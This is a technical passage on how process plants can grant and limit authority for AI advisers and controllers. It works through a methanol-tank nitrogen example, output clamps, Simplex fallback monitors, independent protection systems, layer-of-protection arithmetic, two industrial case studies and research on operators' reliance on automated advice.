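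Suppose two AI controllers supply nitrogen to a tank. The first is allowed to vary the flow by 5% for ten minutes. The second is allowed to set it anywhere from zero to fully open, all night, even while people are working on the tank. Both act and then notify the operator, so both are at level 7, and they would also get the same four scores under Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme. Yet the first is a minor convenience, while the second could destroy the tank.

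The levels of automation can be ambiguous. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes level 6 as the machine acting and informing the operator, who then has a set time to intervene, whereas the usual wording puts that time before the action. The order matters a great deal when the operator can't undo the action, such as venting a tank of toxic gas, but hardly matters for a valve the operator can put back.

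Researchers disagree about whether such scales are useful in design. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, wants to improve them by adding detailed accounts of how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, would consider giving them up. They report that Kaber defends levels as handy and as the best that researchers can currently offer designers. They reply that a scale that predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

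Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence builds on a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects performance, workload and situation awareness (knowing the plant's state and where it is heading). Only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Most of the correlations between the degree of automation and these outcomes were zero. In their own experiment, situation awareness improved as the procedures became more automated, the opposite of the usual prediction.

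Five experiments is a small sample, and the method ranks results by statistical significance, so a zero can mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Their examples from practice are more persuasive. Several airlines began with rigid levels for cockpit automation and dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fall in order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

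The scales still have defenders. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that adjusting the underlying model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the US nuclear regulator, found that 112 of the 123 sources in their review discussed levels, and that most recommended levels 5 and 6. This shows that the idea is popular, but not that it works. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the 1978 scale was never meant as guidance for design. It is still a quick way to start a conversation about what a machine will do, but a duty holder then has to write down whatever the scale leaves unspecified.

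### An adviser for a methanol tank

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes one AI adviser in enough detail to write such a document for it. The adviser is for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump draws liquid methanol from a tank, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space. Too little nitrogen can make the tank collapse inwards, and too much can make it burst. The safe pressure is between 101,200 and 102,600 pascals (Pa), a band less than 1.5% wide. An automatic controller normally keeps the pressure in this band with a nitrogen flow of about 3.9 to 4 cubic metres per hour (m³/h).

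The adviser uses a probabilistic model that engineers built largely from the physical equations of the process. It looks for faults by checking whether the plant's readings are consistent with each other. For two readings *a* and *b*, the measure of conflict is ln[P(*a*)·P(*b*) / P(*a* and *b*)], and a value above zero suggests that something is wrong.

In this invented example, the valve is on automatic 90% of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, and the two coincide 1% of the time. The result is ln(0.045/0.01), or about 1.5. The model then tests possible faults. Suppose the controller is broken 1% of the time, and a broken controller, a low flow and the automatic setting occur together 0.9% of the time. Including that fault changes the result to ln(0.00045/0.009), or about −3. This removes the conflict, so the model outputs a broken controller as the fault.

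Next it calculates the expected utility of each possible action *a*, EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*)·P(*h* | readings), where *h* is a possible outcome and U is its value. The values are financial, and an exploded tank costs about $1 million. The model looks ahead in ten one-minute steps and picks the actions with the highest expected utility.

When the automatic controller fails, the model recommends switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. It gives a range because it divides each variable into intervals to keep the calculation manageable. A second AI then picks a precise value, in this case 5.6 m³/h. This AI is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a score that falls as the process moves away from its set points. If it picks a value outside the model's interval, the software discards the value and keeps the interval.

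A failure of the nitrogen supply is harder to diagnose. The model at first attributes the problem to the control valve. After ten seconds the flow still does not match the set point, so the model diagnoses a supply failure and recommends the backup, which takes two minutes to start. Meanwhile, it recommends reducing the pump's power so that the pressure falls more slowly.

The gas law behind the model can also be used to estimate how long a recommendation stays useful. At constant temperature, the pressure changes at a rate of about P·(F − L)/V, where F is the flow of nitrogen in, L is the flow of methanol out and V is the volume of gas in the tank. Since 4 m³/h normally keeps the pressure steady, L must be about 4 m³/h. If the tank contains 40 m³ of gas (an assumed figure), a flow of 5.6 m³/h raises the pressure by 68 Pa a minute and crosses the whole safe band in 21 minutes. In a nearly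 full tank with 10 m³ of gas, this takes about five minutes. The recommended 5.6 m³/h is therefore for restoring lost pressure, and an operator should not leave the valve at that setting.

### Permission to advise

Mietkiewicz and colleagues did not write a delegation for their adviser, but a duty holder that installed it would need one. Any limits and times here that do not come from their design are illustrative.

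The function should be limited to naming the likely fault and recommending a nitrogen flow when automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails. The same software can advise on pump power and reactor cooling, but those functions need separate permissions, because good advice about nitrogen is not evidence that the software's advice about a reactor will be good.

The adviser may read the tank's pressure and liquid level, the nitrogen flow, the pump's power and whether the valve is on automatic. It may change only its own panel on the operator's display. The simulated plant has 80 alarms as well as nuisance alarms, and a later version of the software might offer to hide those it rated unimportant. The adviser's authority does not cover this. Hiding an alarm might look harmless, but it can do as much damage as moving a valve, so the company should treat it as a new function.

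Advice needs numerical limits too. Checking against the model's interval would catch a neural network's suggestion of 12 m³/h, but not a wrong diagnosis, because the interval depends on the diagnosis. Engineers should therefore set outer limits that the AI cannot alter, such as 3 to 7 m³/h, and block any recommendation outside them. They might also let the recommended figure change no more than once a minute unless the diagnosis changes, so that the operator does not have to keep responding to a fluctuating number.

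Those limits apply only in certain plant states. *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes a convenient table for setting this out, with a row for each situation and a column for each function, showing who or what performs it. For the adviser, one row would cover steady production with a failed controller, when the range of 3 to 7 applies. Another would cover the two-minute switch to the backup supply, when the model's predicted flow is only 0 to 1.5 and the useful advice is about the pump. For start-up, tank filling and maintenance, the entry would be "no advice" until somebody had tested the adviser in those conditions.

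Each recommendation should expire after a minute unless the model renews it from fresh readings. The AI's permission should also expire, perhaps after six months, so that somebody has to read the records before renewing it.

The shift supervisor may turn the adviser on, and any operator may turn it off without giving a reason. Some designs change the division of work automatically, for example when an operator's performance drops or physiological measurements suggest overload. Dickerson and colleagues report that most of the papers they reviewed preferred to let people decide, and that the US regulator's existing guidance does not adequately cover what should trigger an automatic change.

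The company should decide in advance what operators do when the AI's advice conflicts with written procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues intended their adviser to supplement the plant's procedures, but its instructions are shorter because they include only the necessary actions. An operator could easily take a missing check as permission to skip it. By default, operators should follow the written procedure, but the supervisor should be able to approve a departure aloud and log it afterwards. Without this exception, the company would recreate the rule of word-for-word compliance that drove nuclear workers to improvise in secret.

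An AI that only advises has no control to hand back, but it can stop being useful during an upset. If a sensor fails, or no known fault explains the readings, the panel should immediately show that no advice is available. A blank panel is dangerous because it looks the same as it does when the plant is healthy. The operator also needs to know which step of the written procedure to continue from.

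The records should show the readings, diagnosis and recommendation that the operator saw, when the operator saw them, the software version, and what the operator did next. They should also include the values that the software discarded. A rising number of discards would be an early sign that the neural network no longer suits the plant, and nobody would notice it from the recommendations alone.

The document must specify which software changes cancel the permission. Retraining the neural network should cancel it. So should changing the model's probabilities, its intervals or the cost it assigns to an explosion, since any of these can alter the advice even if the neural network stays the same. Correcting a spelling mistake on the panel should not cancel the permission. The permission should also forbid learning during operation because, as Adelard points out, the company would otherwise have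 to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe.

### Permission to move the valve

Connecting the adviser's output to the nitrogen valve would change almost every item in the permission, even with the same model, because the operator would no longer be there to notice when a recommendation stopped making sense.

| Item | Permission for the nitrogen controller |
|---|---|
| Function | Keep the tank between 101,200 and 102,600 Pa after the normal automatic controller fails |
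| Variables | Read the adviser's instruments and the valve's actual position; change only the nitrogen set point |
| Limits and rates | 3 to 7 m³/h; one immediate step up to 4, then no more than 1 m³/h per minute |
| Plant states | Steady production, main nitrogen supply working, at least 40 m³ of gas in the tank |
| Duration | Ten minutes, which only an operator can renew |
| Engaging and revoking | An operator engages it with the supervisor's agreement; any operator can revoke it with one button |
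| Procedures | Do only the steps that the procedure for a failed controller assigns to it; hand back if the crew starts another procedure involving the tank |
| Hand-back | Three minutes' warning before time runs out; immediate alarm if the pressure passes 102,300 Pa, a sensor fails or the flow does not follow the set point within ten seconds; hold 4 m³/h until an operator accepts control |
| Records | Everything in the adviser's records, plus every valve movement and every transfer of control |
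| Software changes | Any change to the AI, its limits, the valve or the sensors ends automatic control; the AI may go back to advising once engineers have retested its advice |

The adviser's interval of 4 to 7 m³/h would be a poor range for a controller. The pump removes about 4 m³/h, so a controller limited to that interval could raise the pressure or hold it steady but not lower it. An operator following the advice would turn the flow down once the pressure had recovered. To do the same, the controller needs permission to set the flow below 4 m³/h.

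The limits also depend on each other. With 40 m³ of gas in the tank, ten minutes at 7 m³/h raises the pressure by about 1,275 Pa. Pressure that starts at the bottom of the safe band ends just inside the top, but pressure that starts in the middle overshoots, so the permission also sets a pressure at which the controller must hand back control. With only 20 m³ of gas, the rise would be twice as large, and the ten-minute limit would no longer protect the tank.

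Limiting how fast the model can change the valve setting prevents erratic swings, but it also slows the response when the flow has dropped to zero and the tank needs nitrogen quickly. If the flow rose from zero to 4 m³/h at 1 m³/h per minute, the tank pressure would fall by about 340 Pa on the way, nearly a quarter of the safe band. The permission therefore allows one immediate step to 4 m³/h, which cannot do much harm because it roughly matches what the pump removes.

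For the same reason, 4 m³/h is a good setting to hold while the controller hands the valve back to the operator. The danger is that the controller has released the valve but the operator believes it is still in charge, so nobody is controlling the flow. Designers of automated cars have dealt with this by keeping the automation in control until the driver takes hold of the wheel, uses a pedal or presses a button. If the driver does nothing, the car stops. A plant can likewise require the operator to accept control before the controller releases it, and the steady flow gives them time to do so.

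The operator's responsibility also changes when the AI controls the flow instead of advising on it. The operator no longer chooses the flow, but decides whether to engage the AI, watches it and takes over when necessary. The company should include these duties in the job description, and it should not expect the operator to answer for each valve movement as if they had chosen it.

Even this smaller task may be too much if the nitrogen supply fails, because a set point of 4 is then useless. With no nitrogen coming in, the pressure falls by about 170 Pa a minute and drops from the middle of the safe band to the bottom in about four minutes. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the operator has about two minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and switch over. Below the safe band, the risk of losing the tank grows as the pressure falls, but in the model failure is certain only below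 96,800 Pa, which the pressure would take roughly another 26 minutes to reach.

The company can test in a simulator whether its crews can make the switch within two minutes. If they cannot, the permission gives the operator a responsibility they cannot meet, and rewording the permission will not help. The company would have to keep more gas in the tank or let the controller start the backup supply itself.

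## Keeping an AI controller within its limits

A document that limits an AI to setting the nitrogen flow to a methanol tank between 3 and 7 m³/h does not prevent it from commanding 12, so engineers have to place safeguards it cannot alter between the model and the valve. They can clamp its output, check its commands against the state of the plant, and switch to a simpler controller when a limit is close. They also need a protection system that works even if everything else has failed.

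### Clamps and fallback controllers

A clamp takes one line of ordinary code. If the model outputs a flow *u*, the valve receives min(max(*u*, 3), 7), so an output of 12 becomes 7. Another line can stop the flow from changing by more than 1 m³/h per minute. The clamp should run where the AI's software cannot write to it, because otherwise the next update could remove it. A mechanical stop on the valve is stronger because it holds whatever the software does.

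If every flow the clamp allows were always safe, nobody would need to judge whether the model was right. Adelard expects this approach to work only for simple outputs or where something physical limits the harm. It also notes that a random number generator behind the same clamp would be just as safe, so the company still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment.

The methanol tank needs a check that compares the commanded flow with the pressure, in addition to a clamp. With 40 m³ of gas in the tank, a flow of 7 m³/h is sensible when the pressure is low, but it would take the pressure from the middle of the safe band past the upper limit of 102,600 Pa in under six minutes.

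Engineers often use a design called Simplex for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that can keep the system out of danger, and a monitor that switches between them. The design began as a way to try out complex new controllers on dangerous equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simple controller can do much less than the one it replaces. For the tank, the simple controller could just hold the flow at 4 m³/h, which is about what the pump removes.

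The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose it responds at 102,300 Pa, which leaves a margin of 300 Pa, but takes a minute to confirm the reading before it switches. If the AI is holding 7 m³/h, the pressure rises another 128 Pa in that minute. If the valve then drops straight to 4 m³/h, the pressure stops rising at about 102,430 Pa, well inside the band.

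If an engineer applied the AI's limit of 1 m³/h per minute to the valve instead of to the AI's output, the limit would also slow the simple controller that replaces the AI. That controller would need three minutes to bring the flow down, and the pressure would rise by a further 192 Pa, to about 20 Pa above the safe band. Holding 4 m³/h would also be wrong if the pump had stopped, because the pressure would rise by about 170 Pa a minute, so the monitor has to check the pump too.

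A second copy of the AI would make a poor monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults that learned components share. According to *GURU* (2026), the established defence in nuclear plants against a software fault shared by every copy is to use different designs. For the tank, a short calculation using the gas law would be a better check than another neural network trained on the same data.

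### A monitor that is safe and useful

Adelard divides monitors into three kinds: those that check the AI's surroundings, its internal state or its output. An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in the conditions it was built for. For the nitrogen controller, it could check that the main supply is on and that the tank contains at least 40 m³ of gas. It is much harder to check whether a combination of 50 readings resembles the training data. Software that tries to do this has to learn from the same data, so it can have the same gaps, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.

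A health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the model, such as a low confidence score. This score usually comes from the model itself or depends on its output, so Adelard warns engineers not to treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. A 98% confidence score for a flow setting, for example, does not mean the model will be wrong 2% of the time.

A behaviour monitor checks the AI's output against fixed bounds, as the clamp and the pressure check do. Adelard thinks such a monitor may be necessary whenever an AI acts automatically, even under human supervision. For complex systems, the monitor can't recognise every wrong output, because a conventional program able to do that could have replaced the AI. It can only keep the output within a range that engineers have shown to be safe.

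Adelard distinguishes the region where the plant is safe from the region where tests have shown the AI to be effective, and recommends that normal operation stay inside both. Outside its effective region, an AI might control the pressure poorly without endangering anyone. An AI working exactly as designed might still steer towards an unsafe pressure because somebody gave it the wrong target. Monitors should intervene in either case, but the boundary of the effective region is hard to draw because a model can fail under conditions that lie between two in which it passed its tests.

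Tighter bounds make the AI easier to monitor but less useful. Suppose the company clamped the nitrogen flow between 3.9 and 4.1 m³/h. Even a badly wrong command would change the pressure by only about 4 Pa a minute, leaving hours to notice. But the AI would also need about two hours to restore a loss of 500 Pa, compared with four minutes at 7 m³/h. A company could instead let the AI act only in situations it has already tested, but it would lose the AI's ability to handle new ones, which may be why it bought the AI.

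A monitor that intervenes too often creates new problems. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns that frequent failures or false alarms can put stress on operators and other plant systems, even when the AI has no safety function.

Adelard expects that a person will usually have to run the plant after the monitor intervenes, since conventional equipment is unlikely to be able to do the AI's job. The Simplex design makes this handover less abrupt because a simple controller can hold the plant steady for a while. The operator still has to take over after that, and experiments would have to test whether operators can do so in time.

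### Separating control from protection

Clamps and monitors usually run on the same equipment as the rest of the plant's control system. The international standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for the protection system that backs up the control system in refineries and chemical plants. A company must keep the two systems separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise protection, unless it builds the control system to the same safety requirements.

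The standard allows some sharing. If one sensor serves both systems, and its failure could cause an upset and disable the trip, the company must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. It must also look for other common causes of failure. The company cannot claim that a safeguard running on an ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. It cannot claim any risk reduction for a monitor that fails together with the AI controller.

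HSE's guidance on control systems shows that two systems can share many things without anyone noticing, including power supplies, cable routes, rooms and maintenance staff. It suggests defences such as physical separation and equipment with different technology, software or manufacturers. The AI can still read the protection system's instruments if it cannot send anything back.

HSE also distinguishes protection that shuts something off from protection that has to keep supplying something. A trip can stop the methanol tank bursting by closing the nitrogen valve, but gas has to flow in to stop the tank collapsing, and a backup nitrogen supply may fail with the main one if they share a pipe. A spring-loaded valve that lets in air would need no nitrogen supply, but air and methanol vapour can form an explosive mixture, so engineers would keep it as a last resort.

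Standards for AI are at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers information but imposes no requirements. It covers functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. It describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that an AI controls.

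ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of technical specifications, is meant to go further. Part 1 covers requirements, and companies are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. In March 2026 Adelard judged that AI standards were not yet mature enough to provide a solid basis for assessing these systems. For now, the most practical course for a process plant is to treat an AI controller as an ordinary control system that might do anything its clamps permit, and to design the protection to handle that.

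### Two valves at a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller on a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. PID controllers and more advanced conventional methods had not achieved both.

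Yokogawa, the supplier, trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked it against old plant data, including how it responded to past problems, and against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, gives a later account by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The company connected the AI to the valves only after those six months.

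The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators adjusting the column every 15 minutes would have done so about 3,400 times in that period. They did not have to take over, and all the product met its specification. The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of testing. The same model had kept working after modifications to the plant and through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C. AI control used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 the AI had operated for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

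ENEOS Materials let an AI controller set two valves within limits set by fixed rules. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, so, in Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The company did not change the PID loops that already worked well. Operators monitored the column and could switch the AI off, and the company had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

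This is a good example of delegating authority gradually, but the evidence comes from the companies that sold and bought the controller. The 40% saving is relative to manual adjustment, so a better conventional controller might have achieved part of it.

The record also supports only a modest claim about reliability. If a system runs for *T* years without a failure, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that record (the 95% upper limit) is about 3/*T* a year. For four years, that limit is 0.75 failures a year. HSE lets designers claim a rate as low as about 0.09 a year for an ordinary control system, and demonstrating that by running the plant would take about 34 years without a failure. The ENEOS controller may already be that reliable, but its record is too short to show it.

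### One extra rod at a research reactor

PUR-1 is a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Purdue's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares the reactor's output to the power used by about ten microwave ovens. PUR-1 is the only reactor with entirely digital controls that the US regulator has licensed, which makes it convenient for software experiments.

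Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a demonstration announced in July. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous. The loop linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. It moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth small fluctuations in power. The reactor's own safety systems kept final control throughout.

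*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) probably describes this auxiliary rod. The rod it describes belongs to a test rig with its own motor and controller, separate from the reactor's three main control rods. Information leaves the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets data flow only one way, and the software sends commands only to the test rig. The model can therefore disturb the reactor only as much as that one rod can.

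Software can add further limits. Theos and colleagues also describe a predictive controller for the rod that plans each movement within limits on power, reactivity and the rate of power change. In a related project at PUR-1, Chatzidakis (2026) uses fixed rules to restrict the available actions and a model to forecast the effect of each. The software discards any action that would break a safety constraint and picks the highest-scoring action that remains.

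Checking actions in advance works only as well as the forecasts and sensors behind it. Theos and colleagues compared the power predicted by their digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the reactor, with measured power as the reactor twice went from zero to 10%, up to 65% and back to zero. The predictions were off by 9.2% on average, so a monitor that relied on them would need a generous margin. The rod's ultrasonic position sensor also picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave false readings, so the team had to filter the data and move the sensor. An unnoticed false reading could let the rod move past its limit.

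Remote control adds the risk of losing the connection. Encrypting and sending the reactor's data took about 390 milliseconds of a one-second control cycle. When data go missing, the software can estimate the reactor's state from physics until measurements return. But it cannot detect a new fault that the missing data would have revealed, so protection has to stay at the reactor.

Idaho National Laboratory's announcement reports that nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the run. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, so one should still have been present. The announcement doesn't give the length of the run or figures for how much steadier the power became.

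The PUR-1 demonstration is better evidence that a remote loop can work than that an AI can run a reactor safely. The published accounts of PUR-1 and the Yokkaichi column describe no fault that would have forced a limit or safety system to stop the AI. Engineers therefore have to estimate separately how much protection those safeguards would provide.

### Multiplying the layers

The earlier estimate for the distillation column was a simple layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), the usual method in process plants. For one way in which an accident could start, an analyst multiplies its frequency by the probability P that each layer fails when needed:

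accident frequency = initiating frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose an AI controller fails and starts a pressure upset 0.1 times a year. An operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and the protection system fails one time in 100. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years.

A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent this accident without help from the others and does not depend on whatever started the upset. Suppose the tank's pressure sensor drifts and reads too low. The controller adds nitrogen to correct a shortage that does not exist. An AI adviser reads the same sensor and tells the operator that the pressure is normal. If that adviser is the operator's only check, the operator has no reason to act, and the probability that they fail to respond is close to 1 instead of 0.1.

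| Situation | Initiating frequency | Operator fails | Protection fails | Accident frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has an independent alarm | 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Operator relies on an adviser that shares the controller's data | 0.1 a year | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻³ a year |
| Protection system also uses the faulty sensor | 0.1 a year | 1 | 1 | 0.1 a year |

The accident is ten times as likely in the second row, although the control room has the same number of people and one more AI. In the last row, a single faulty sensor is enough to cause the accident. The Buncefield depot was in much the same position in 2005, because its alarms relied on the stuck gauge and its independent switch did not work.

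Giving the operator no credit may be too harsh, because many controller failures have nothing to do with the sensor. If the model behaves erratically while the readings are correct, even an adviser with the same data might alert the operator. Suppose bad shared data cause 30% of the controller's failures, and the operator always fails in those cases but fails at the usual rate of one in ten in the rest. The average probability that the operator fails is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the accident frequency is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

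This correction is fair if the company can support the 30%. But the shared data would then account for about 81% of the accidents (0.3/0.37), so they would still be the first thing to fix. If nobody can list all the ways an AI could fail, the 30% would be mostly guesswork, which is a good reason to give no credit until the company has evidence.

The initiating frequency can be equally uncertain. Four years without a failure does not rule out a rate of 0.75 failures a year. At that rate, the accident frequency would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year even with an independent operator.

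### What a human in the loop adds

People usually say a human is "in the loop" when someone must approve an AI's important decisions, and "on the loop" when someone supervises and can intervene. An analyst can't tell from either phrase how much the human reduces the risk. By HSE's figures, an operator's response might reduce it by a factor of 10, or of 100 with exceptional care. If the operator has only the same information as the failed AI, the response might not reduce the risk at all.

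Adelard likewise warns that operators cannot see some AI failures, or cannot tell them from correct behaviour, so a company cannot assume that operators will intervene. For example, if the AI gives a plausible but wrong pressure value, even an alert, well-trained operator who is free to overrule it may have no reason to do so.

Claiming more than a factor of ten requires considerable work, and HSE then treats the alarm system, including the operator, as safety equipment. The industry guidance it cites recommends alarms that are independent of the control system, with a written response to each that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An AI adviser that composes a new recommendation for each upset does not fit this description well. It might still help the operator, but the company should not use it to justify claiming more than a factor of ten.

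Requiring approval before the action does not automatically add another layer of protection either. If an operator approves a flow of 7 m³/h because the pressure display reads too low, that approval helps cause the upset. An analyst who also credits the same operator with noticing the mistake, using the same display, counts one check twice.

The operators of the Yokkaichi column had working alarms and could switch the AI off. A company would have to ask whether the alarms used the same level sensor as the AI, which is not clear from the published accounts. If they did, an analyst could count the operators as a safeguard against a fault in the model but not against a fault in the sensor.

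A second pressure sensor of a different make, with its own alarm, could restore the operator's factor of ten for the methanol tank. An AI controller that failed a tenth as often would give the same calculated result, but demonstrating that failure rate would take about 300 years of trouble-free running.

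## When operators follow automated advice

A second pressure sensor helps an operator catch an AI adviser's mistake only if the operator checks the sensor and acts on the reading. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to automated advice. Most participants were students or members of the public, so a company has to be careful about using the results to predict what a trained crew would do.

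### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is the belief that a system will help, whereas reliance is the observable behaviour of doing what it recommends. An operator might distrust an adviser but follow it because there is no time for anything else, or praise it in a questionnaire and then ignore it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

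Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors, each of which has killed people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of under-reliance. In 1988, the combat system of the US warship Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a case of over-reliance. In 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted automated classifications of two friendly aircraft as threats and fired on them, killing three people.

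An operator who agrees with an automated adviser has not necessarily relied on it, because both might have reached the same diagnosis separately. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore asked people for their own answer first, then showed them the advice and let them change their answer. The informative cases are those where the first answer differs from the advice. Experimenters can count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

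Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as raising the nitrogen flow to a methanol tank whose pressure is already too high. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as overlooking a falling pressure because the adviser's panel shows no alert. Stein points out that the lack of an alert may mean only that the system cannot detect the problem.

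### When a human check helps

A company might ask an operator to approve every recommendation because two checks seem better than one. A simple model shows when they are. Suppose the advice is right with probability *r*. The operator wrongly rejects right advice with probability *f*, and replaces wrong advice with the right action with probability *d*. If rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong action, the probability that the final decision is right is:

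*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*d*

Suppose the advice is right 95% of the time (*r* = 0.95), and the operator rejects 2% of the right recommendations (*f* = 0.02) and corrects 30% of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.3). Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator rejects 19 of the 950 right ones and corrects 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The joint accuracy is 0.946, slightly worse than the 0.95 from following every recommendation. The operator's check improves accuracy only if *d* is greater than *rf*/(1 − *r*), which is 0.38 here.

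Reaching 0.38 may be harder than it sounds because an operator must both notice that the advice is wrong and find the right action. An operator who notices half of the wrong recommendations and finds the right action in 60% of those cases has a *d* of only 0.3.

Better advice is harder still for an operator to improve on. If the advice is right 99% of the time and the operator still rejects 2% of correct advice (*f* = 0.02), overall accuracy falls even if the operator corrects every wrong recommendation. To raise accuracy, that operator would have to reject less than about 1% of correct advice.

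In this example, the adviser still helps an operator who would be right 90% of the time alone, raising that figure to 94.6%. However, the operator's approval does not make the decisions more accurate than the advice alone.

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Let *W* be the harm from acting on wrong advice and *R* the harm from rejecting right advice. The check is then worthwhile if *d* is greater than *rf*/(1 − *r*) × *R*/*W*. If acting on wrong advice is ten times as harmful, for example because it could burst a tank, *d* needs to exceed only 0.038. If rejecting right advice is ten times as harmful, for example because it delays an urgent shutdown, *d* would have to exceed 3.8, which is impossible. A company should therefore decide separately for each kind of action whether to require approval, as plants already do by exempting trips.

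In practice, *r*, *f* and *d* are probably linked, although the model treats them as separate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving *r* might therefore reduce *d*. The AI is also likely to be wrong in unusual upsets, when operators are least sure of themselves, so a *d* measured on familiar faults would be too high.

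### The formaldehyde plant experiments

The most detailed recent evidence from a simulated process plant concerns the adviser for the methanol tank. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 participants into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and an alarm list that was not sorted by priority. The second had paper procedures and a sorted list. The third had a sorted list and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI adviser as well.

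Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. They trained for an hour, then spent an hour dealing with three faults. The first two, described earlier, were failures of the tank's pressure controller and its nitrogen supply. In the third, a fault in the cooling system set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating.

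The analysis covered 87 participants. Sorting the alarms made little difference to the first two faults but significantly reduced errors in the third. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little. Adding the AI adviser made recovery from the first two faults much faster. For the second, it also led to more accurate settings and less serious consequences. But it hardly helped with the third, and it did not significantly reduce the final error rate for any of the three.

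In the hardest scenario, sorting the alarms, a conventional improvement, seems to have helped more than the AI. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the adviser affected speed. Amazu and colleagues compared each pair of groups on about 30 measures, so one or two differences would look significant by chance, and the reduction in errors from sorting the alarms (*p* = 0.034) could be one of them.

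Mietkiewicz and colleagues give more detailed figures in a comparison of 25 people with the adviser and 23 without. They analysed performance for 21 people in each group. The participants appear to be largely the same people as in the third and fourth groups of the larger experiment, so the two sets of results do not independently confirm each other.

| Fault | Average time to take manual control | Second measure |
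|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 seconds without the adviser, 107 with it | Setting the nitrogen flow: 339 seconds without, 259 with* |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 without, 63 with | Starting the backup: 361 without, 155 with |
| Reactor cooling | 190 without, 117 with* | Keeping the reactor under control (longer is better): 788 without, 680 with* |

*Not a statistically significant difference.

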